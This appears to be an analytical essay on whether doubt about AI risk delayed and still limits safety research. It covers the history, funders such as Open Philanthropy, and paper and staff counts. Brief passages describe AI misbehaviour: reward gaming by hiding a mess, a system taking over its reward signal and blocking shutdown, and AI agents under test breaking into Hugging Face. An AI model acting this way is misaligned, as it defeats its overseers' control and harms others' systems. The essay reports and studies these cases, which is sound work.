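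Public concern can change what scientists study only if it influences the people who control budgets. In the United States, that includes Congress, which funds the National Science Foundation. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly the same answers on AI.

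The staff were about right about voters' priorities, judging by the Puck and Argument polls that followed. A politician who looked only at voters' top priorities would have seen little reason to spend more on AI safety. But the survey had no question about research budgets, and it came before September's warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide the outcome. That could help or harm safety research, depending on what those officials believe.

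Foundations are further removed from public opinion, because they spend their donors' money and don't answer to voters. Their staff read the same news as everyone else, so news coverage could increase both public concern and grants. The ten philanthropies that promised money in November 2023 for work on present harms did so after a year of intense publicity about AI, but the timing alone can't show whether public opinion influenced them. Interviews with the people who approved the grants would be better evidence.

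Public opinion may influence research more through regulation, since testing requirements create demand for safety researchers. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

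## Whether dismissal delayed safety research before 2023

AI safety research was a tiny field for decades. In August 2015, two of its main organisations, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, still had budgets of only about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Yampolskiy argues that misplaced skepticism keeps resources away from safety work. But the field could also have stayed small because nobody knew what to do, and skepticism can be common without stopping anyone from working on safety. Showing that skepticism caused a delay requires finding people who could have done useful work sooner but didn't, because they or their funders doubted the danger.

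### Warnings that led to no research

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) discussed machine intelligence in a BBC radio talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) recounts that he expected thinking machines to take control eventually. He called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it happened at all, it would probably be within a thousand years. People had little reason to start work on a danger that might be centuries away.

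Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines because they assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that people had not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that fast machines would act before anyone understood what they were doing. If the rules of a war game didn't match what the country wanted, a machine trained on it might win on points at the cost of national survival. ChatGPT's makers had to deal with this mismatch, known as the King Midas problem, more than 60 years later.

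Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes his claim that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", so any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's. Samuel was a reasoned skeptic, since he had read Wiener and gave reasons for disagreeing. But he didn't answer Wiener's best examples, in which a machine with no will of its own carries out a badly chosen instruction. In later comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

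In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it (reproduced on Bookmate). Good also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted on a Roanoke College page), so someone who agreed with him would have worked on making AI more capable.

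The press covered Wiener's views, so obscurity doesn't explain why no research programme followed. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline about them, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and *U.S. News & World Report* interviewed him at length. Samuel, a leading expert, doubted the danger in his reply. However, none of these accounts mentions anyone who proposed safety research in those years and was refused. The computers of the time played decent amateur chess, and it is hard to say what a safety researcher would have studied.

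### What the AI winters taught researchers

The first long AI winter came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government, which then cut its support for the field. American funders also lost patience. Another winter came in the late 1980s, when companies found that "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and failed outside narrow tasks.

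Researchers who lived through an AI winter learned that they could lose their grants by promising too much. They had reason to be just as wary of warning about superintelligence, because a paper on controlling it implies that it is achievable. A cautious scientist might have avoided the subject without forming an opinion on the danger.

This is a believable account of why the subject had a bad reputation, but there is little direct evidence that the reputation stopped anyone from working on safety. The winters also gave researchers a sound reason for doubt, since the field's boldest predictions had failed. But they could also lead people to expect too little progress. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite a 2008 warning that another winter might arrive in the 2010s. That decade brought the rise of deep learning, which trains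 many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Leading AI researchers first tried to assess these fears together in 2008, when AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent critics of warnings about superintelligence, among the panel's members. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975.

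Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They contrasted AI scientists, who were often disappointed by their field's progress, with biologists who had faced fast and alarming developments. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These included protecting privacy, making AI systems explain their reasoning, and preparing for criminals who might use AI in malware.

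The panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes, so they did not dismiss the whole subject. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate how likely it was. Yampolskiy quotes the panel at length in a passage about people who deny AI risk, but his quotation stops just before the sentence where the panel calls for this research.

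Little research on loss of control followed at first. In slides from about five years later, called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but had "no high urgency". The warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist to the panel. By the time of the slides, a good number of researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear, which let programmers connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. He now saw "many interesting research opportunities" in safeguards, such as proving limits on a system's behaviour or having a separate AI module watch over it. In 2014 Horvitz built on the panel's work by starting a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects.

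So the panel's doubt probably did lower the priority of research on loss of control, at least among its own members. But Selman attributes the later change to better technology rather than to anyone's answering the panel's objections, which makes the original judgement look more like a response to slow progress than a refusal to think. There is also no record of a safety project that lost money because of the report. Its influence on outsiders is harder to trace. Anyone looking for expert opinion in 2009 would have read that scientists were comfortable, but the interim report gave few reasons for their comfort beyond the field's slow progress. (When another AAAI panel examined the future of AI in 2025, AGI was the first topic its members chose to discuss on video, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).)

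### A funder's doubt

The best-documented case of doubt affecting funding is Holden Karnofsky's. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and later led Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He first heard about AI risk in 2007 from supporters of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls finding the topic fascinating and the basic logic understandable. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and many people he spoke to found its ideas silly. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them.

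In June 2010, Holden Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that the risks were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he didn't think giving to the Singularity Institute would do much good. He began studying the institute more closely in 2011, partly because donors kept asking him about it, and published a long critique of it in May 2012.

Karnofsky's (2012) first objection was that the institute wanted to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals matched human values, without being able to test the theory in practice. He thought that switching on such a powerful system would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design.

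Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Tools and "agents" both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool only reports that action, while an agent takes it. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Since nearly all software worked as a tool, he expected AGI to do the same. Yudkowsky had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument too vague.

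Finally, he doubted that anyone could know enough about future AI to do useful work on it. He compared some of the institute's research to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use", and thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

The institute had few accomplishments that outsiders could recognise, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from it and suggested that those who cared about existential risk could save the money for better opportunities. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of the critique and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

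Karnofsky wasn't dismissing AI risk in 2012. He had read a great deal of the institute's work and called existential risk a fairly promising area for donors. Earlier, he had treated experts' silence about AI risk as evidence against it. That is closer to dismissal, though it was a sensible shortcut for someone who knew little computer science. Silence is only informative if the experts have examined the question, and he later concluded that most of them hadn't.

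It isn't clear how much funding the institute lost because of the critique. Its budget was about $540,000 in 2009 and it spent $1.65 million in 2015, so other donors kept giving. It might have grown faster with GiveWell's support.

### How he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious, but often had no particular argument against them. When his team began looking into AI risk in January 2014, it wanted to know whether the experts' inactivity came from justified confidence, and by June he guessed that it didn't.

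Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the institute had, only more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which is evidence against the idea that experts had found the flaws long ago.

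In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants to researchers. Karnofsky thought the letter's language was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the conference convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He decided that no academic field had real expertise on the question, so he gave little weight to the lack of expert support.

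Technical progress also influenced Karnofsky. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much "reward" as possible, such as points in a video game. He realised that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that the inner workings of neural networks might be hard to inspect. Events have supported his change of mind. The first version of ChatGPT mostly produced text for people to use, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that acted on their own, and a model under test had broken into Hugging Face.

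In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had. His team had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, seeking out critics, and 25 had agreed. The team found fewer strong skeptics than it expected, although a few well-known researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the subject.

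A skeptic could argue that social influence helped to end Karnofsky's doubt as well as to cause it. Over the same years he grew closer to the effective altruism community, which had introduced him to the idea, and he says that his growing respect for it made him more open to its arguments. He himself acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber." He didn't feel that he had been stubborn or had missed obvious logical errors. He granted that his earlier views might have been muddled in some ways, but said it "took the weight of new evidence" to move him.

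### What the reversal paid for

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) calls his shift from skeptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. The organisation was giving away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and had deliberately given a few leaders a lot of control over where the money went. The table shows some of the grants that followed.

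| Year | Recipient | Grant | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over 5 years | $1.1 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 over 5 years | $2.4 million |

The Berkeley grant is the clearest example of money making research possible. Open Philanthropy, which had recently doubted the cause, supported the launch of a centre led by Russell, as it explains in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from a US defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already accounted for or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without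 substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, so the centre might have opened later with government money.

Open Philanthropy took AI risk seriously, but its doubts about MIRI's research approach limited how many researchers MIRI could hire. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. The funder first asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review MIRI's recent work, which was mostly abstract mathematics about how an ideal reasoning system should behave. One of its own staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student, and agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to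 transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of the proposed first year's money, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work on defining the alignment problem.

The same review includes some of the best evidence that the subject's reputation kept researchers away. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and some reluctant to do safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, people warning about AI risk caused part of the dismissal. Critch and Krueger likewise thought that science-fiction coverage had put some academics off. All these observers were worried about AI, and none named a person who gave up a safety project, so we can't tell from their evidence how many researchers the field lost.

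### The public argument of 2015 and 2016

While this money was arriving, some famous researchers were telling the public not to worry. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too distant to work on productively. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe there. The comparisons differ on whether anyone was already building the dangerous technology. By 2015 several companies had said that they aimed to build AGI, which favours Russell's comparison, but none had a convincing plan for doing so.

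In September 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. He had asked AAAI fellows, a group of distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied.

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
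| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni concluded that for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Three quarters of the fellows expected it eventually, and Bostrom had never claimed it was close. Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll couldn't support the headline. The AI Impacts survey of the same year included a question about safety research, and about half of the respondents wanted it to have more priority. Still, the fellows' answers fit Ng's view that the problem was far away, and they would have reassured a reader who thought distant problems could wait.

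These comments show that prominent researchers doubted the danger, but not that their doubt held back safety research. The field's funding was growing faster than ever before, and the poll appeared a month after Open Philanthropy's grant to Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute reported that nearly 300 teams had applied for its first round of grants and 37 had won one. Ng and Etzioni may have discouraged students or donors without anyone recording it, but the number of applications suggests that money was scarcer than interest. There may have been few applicants earlier partly because there was hardly anyone to apply to.

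### Safety work without superintelligence

In June 2016 six researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The lead authors were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed AI systems. They used the example of a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to.
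- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depended on seeing no mess.
- Its owner might not have time to check everything it did.
- It might try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might behave badly in a place unlike the one where it learned.

Each of these is also a problem for a much more powerful system. Karnofsky's May 2016 post describes an extreme version of the second, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, sets it to the maximum and prevents anyone from switching it off. But a machine learning researcher could work on the cleaning robot without an opinion about extinction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion too speculative.

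"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made safety look like ordinary machine learning, with experiments that a student could run and publish. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write it, were also the four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. They took the long-term danger seriously and helped find a way to study it that skeptics could accept.

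In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They noted that researchers tended to explain relevant work through smaller safety and ethics problems because those were more concrete. They thought this brought useful collaborations, but warned that a method that works on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and give people false confidence. They also blamed a wider habit in computer science of writing about a technology's benefits and leaving out its harms, which is separate from doubt about AI risk.

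The paper's framing is therefore indirect evidence that doubt influenced research. The paper uses examples chosen for readers who would have been put off by talk of superintelligence. This changed how people described safety research and which problems they chose, and it probably increased the total amount of safety research.

### Whether earlier work would have helped

Skepticism delayed no useful safety research if none was possible before modern AI existed. Karnofsky pressed this point in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute. In notes published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally. When he admitted that nobody knew when they would be needed, Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

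The history of AI partly supports him. According to Selman, many researchers had abandoned neural networks before deep learning succeeded, and few expected the breakthrough. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but needed far more data and computing power. A safety researcher in 2000 would probably have studied systems built from explicit rules, and much of that work would have been useless for language models. MIRI did start early, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought its mathematics would be of little use for deep learning.

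But some early research did last, and skeptics, including Etzioni and Ng, did part of it. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld proposed ways to stop software agents from doing damage while carrying out orders, a problem close to that of the robot and the vase. Yampolskiy calls Etzioni an early leader in AI safety for this work. In 2000 Ng and Russell published methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, which Karnofsky's 2016 post listed as a promising way to teach AI human values. Doubt about the danger therefore doesn't always prevent useful work, though it may leave nobody with a reason to develop the work further.

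The strongest counterexample to the claim that early safety work was premature is an experiment from 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, trained a system by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The experiment needed deep learning but not a large language model, so researchers could do valuable safety work at least five years before ChatGPT was released.

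Karnofsky gave up the claim that safety research was premature partly because he had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case its methods might resemble existing ones. He had also heard about specific technical problems that seemed worth solving however long transformative AI took to arrive. He argued that even if the solutions turned out to be useless, the people who worked on them would be ready for later problems.

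That last argument affects any estimate of what was lost during his four years of doubt. If he had changed his mind in 2012 and immediately found $1.1 million a year for technical research, the rate of the later Berkeley grant, he would have spent $4.4 million by 2016. If Ord was right to value such early technical research at less than a tenth of later work, that spending might have been worth no more than $440,000 of later research. But at an assumed $80,000 a year per student, the same money would have supported about 14 PhD students, who would have finished in about 2017, when the leading companies were starting to build safety teams and MIRI was hoping to employ nine core researchers.

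Those 14 researchers would have needed supervisors as well as money, and few AI professors had shown any interest in the subject by 2012. Russell, who later became an obvious choice of supervisor, did not join the public warnings until 2014.

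## Whether doubt limits safety funding, publications and staff today

AI safety research has far more money than it had when Karnofsky changed his mind. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The field grew even though many AI researchers doubted the danger throughout those years. Their doubt may still keep the field smaller than it would otherwise be, but so may competition between companies and a shortage of experienced researchers.

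### Donors and governments

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for the main philanthropic funders of AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
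| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $10 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

The totals include some money twice, because these funders sometimes give to one another. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own, and the 2026 figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far. Even so, philanthropic funding probably more than tripled in a year.

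Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is about $400 for every dollar in the table. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because most safety research needs no data centre of its own and the table omits AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

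Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants gives two main reasons for the increase. First, transformative AI now seems likely to arrive sooner, judging by AI's rapid progress, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the technology. Second, new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to prepare for their money. The first reason is direct evidence that beliefs affect spending, but the belief that changed was about timing, since the funder had already treated AI as a major danger for a decade. The funder is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so its AI grants might have grown somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

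Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total, and a typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Doubt among thousands of AI researchers may therefore affect philanthropic funding less than the opinions of a few dozen grantmakers and donors do.

Governments spend much less on grants of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that included companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Coefficient Giving committed roughly ten times as much in August 2026 alone. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round, but the institute later said on its *The Alignment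 Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It did not explain the change and expects to offer other academic grants, so the change is not evidence of growing doubt.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million for research on making machine learning systems safe. Open Philanthropy had given $5 million to the programme, so donors worried about catastrophe paid for part of what looks like government spending. NSF has since archived the programme.

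NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started another program in 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attacks. DARPA expected to pay universities between $750,000 and $3 million per project for up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August but no active projects. DARPA presents the research as a way to improve national security and help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, so an official who thinks human extinction from AI is impossible could still approve it.

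### Safety's share of AI papers

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO used a machine learning model to find the articles among English-language research on AI. No definition of AI safety was widely accepted, so ETO wrote its own and made it very broad.

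ETO's *AI safety* page, which has newer figures, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million, so safety made up roughly 3% of AI articles. Medicine made up about 10%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

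Safety research made up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones in ETO's count, which leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Doubt doesn't obviously explain the difference, since AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others. In both countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole.

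Other studies find larger shares because they look at different groups of papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities.

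| Papers examined | What counts as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | about 3% |
| Three machine learning conferences, 2019 | Misalignment and risks from the most advanced AI | 0.3% |
| The same conferences, 2026 so far | The same | 8.3% |
| Generative AI papers from leading institutions | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

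ETO defines safety research more broadly than the conference study but finds a smaller share, because it compares safety with all AI research, including applications such as crop monitoring and cancer diagnosis. The conference study covers only core machine learning papers, and its definition of safety excludes work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability. Any single percentage quoted to show that researchers neglect safety therefore depends on what safety research is compared with.

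Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted safety papers by the risks they addressed, counting some papers more than once. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

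| Risk | Papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Too little monitoring, including systems nobody can interpret | 72 | 15.2% |
| Badly specified systems | 66 | 13.9% |
| Too little control, including goals that differ from people's | 57 | 12.0% |
| Dangerous actions while a system is learning | 54 | 11.4% |
| Deliberate attacks | 49 | 10.3% |
| Conditions that change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
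| Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction | 20 | 4.2% |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are among the 20 in the last row. Those few and the 57 on control, many of which concern misaligned goals, make up 16% of the 383 papers. Someone who counts only work on runaway AI as safety research would therefore exclude most of the papers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broad definition of AI safety. They argue that tying safety to extinction may exclude researchers who work on it for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the risk of extinction resist safety measures in general. They also hope a broader field would attract more money. The success of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports their view, since the paper gave skeptics a reason to work on problems that also matter for far more powerful systems.

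But a search for the word "robust" inevitably found many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also excluded online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the research on losing control of AI appears. A broad count can also hide a shortage of work on particular topics. The conference study classed 657 papers as interpretability, but only 34 as scheming and deception by AI and nine as AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. Those 43 papers are fewer than one in a thousand of all accepted papers.

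### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year and 500 on related subjects such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates are partly guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The analysis puts technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, but readers thought some of these numbers were too low. One reader calculated from earlier revisions that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

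Six hundred is about 0.4% of the 165,226 researchers on O'Donovan and colleagues' list, and double the estimate would still be only 0.7%.

These counts miss most researchers who work on safety alongside other work. The conference study could check the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The study probably missed about a tenth of these links, but most of the recent growth still came from outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Ordinary machine learning researchers were taking up the subject in large numbers, which suggests that most of the field no longer refused to consider it.

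### Why researchers ask for more than they do

In 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, and such work made up about 3% of AI research by ETO's broad count. These figures conflict less than they may seem to, because respondents did not say what share they wanted. Even if they all wanted to double the 3%, 94% of research could still be about other topics. The conference figures, which rose especially sharply between 2023 and 2024, also suggest that the field has partly acted on its wishes.

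A researcher may also sincerely want more safety research and still hope that someone else will do it. A computer vision specialist who switches to alignment may spend two years learning the subject and publish little in that time. That could set back her own career, while she would share any reduction in risk with everyone else.

The doubt about timing that AI Impacts found could add to this reluctance. Someone who thinks alignment is no more urgent than other problems in AI might support a larger safety budget and vote for a colleague's grant without changing her own research.

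### Shortages of people, projects and access

A field can only grow as fast as its scarcest resource allows. In a simple model,

researchers at work = the smallest of (budget ÷ cost per researcher), (people willing to do the work) and (mentors × trainees per mentor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors offer $200 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each. Two thousand people want the jobs, but the field has only 100 experienced mentors, who can each supervise five people, so only 500 can start. Persuading another thousand skeptics or raising another $100 million would not increase that number unless some of the new people or money added mentors.

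The real field seems to resemble this example. Training fellowships, which pair newcomers with established researchers, may produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, and many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers have few senior staff to supervise new hires, so they want people who can work fairly independently. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its grantmaking.

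Today's shortage of mentors could be a delayed effect of past doubt about AI risk. Someone with ten years' experience in 2026 began in 2016, when few professors would supervise AI safety research. A survey of current opinion would miss this effect if those professors have since changed their minds.

A lack of useful projects is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2012. The 2025 *Expert Survey* of research priorities asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research by importance and by how much progress researchers could make. The areas they rated most promising included tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking and deception, and better oversight of AI agents. Specialists may overrate their own field, and people who think the subject hopeless are unlikely to become specialists in it. But several areas now have clear next steps, which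 Karnofsky could not find when he criticised the Singularity Institute.

Conference papers don't closely follow these priorities. Of the 2,328 safety papers, only 55 were about testing for dangerous abilities and 53 about monitoring. Companies and government institutes do much of this testing and often publish the results outside conferences, so the true imbalance is smaller. Studying the inside of a small public model may also be easier than testing a powerful one.

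The British programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many researchers were clearly willing to do alignment work if someone paid for it. The institute did not say how many of the 41 unsuccessful finalists it would have funded with a larger budget, so it is unclear whether money or good proposals were scarcer.

Some research also requires computing power and access that universities lack. The UK AI Security Institute offers grant recipients cloud computing, and its own staff have priority access to leading models. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for more computing power. But AI companies' newest models may be the most important to study, and outsiders can examine them only if the companies agree. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped carry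 out an independent investigation.

### Companies whose leaders say they are worried

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have money, computing power and access to their own models, and their leaders all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If these companies still spend little on safety, the reason can't be that their leaders publicly doubt the risk.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had turned down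 the team's requests for more processors and never delivered the 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been only about 2% of the total by mid-2025. Outsiders cannot tell from the result whether OpenAI's leaders believed in the danger less than they said, or believed in it but still gave the processors to products that customers were paying for.

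Published research is a poor guide to how companies divide their resources. ETO warns that company research may never become public, so a company could do a lot of safety work and publish little of it. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation and medical uses. They blame commercial incentives, but the share was only 6% for universities, which have no products to protect.

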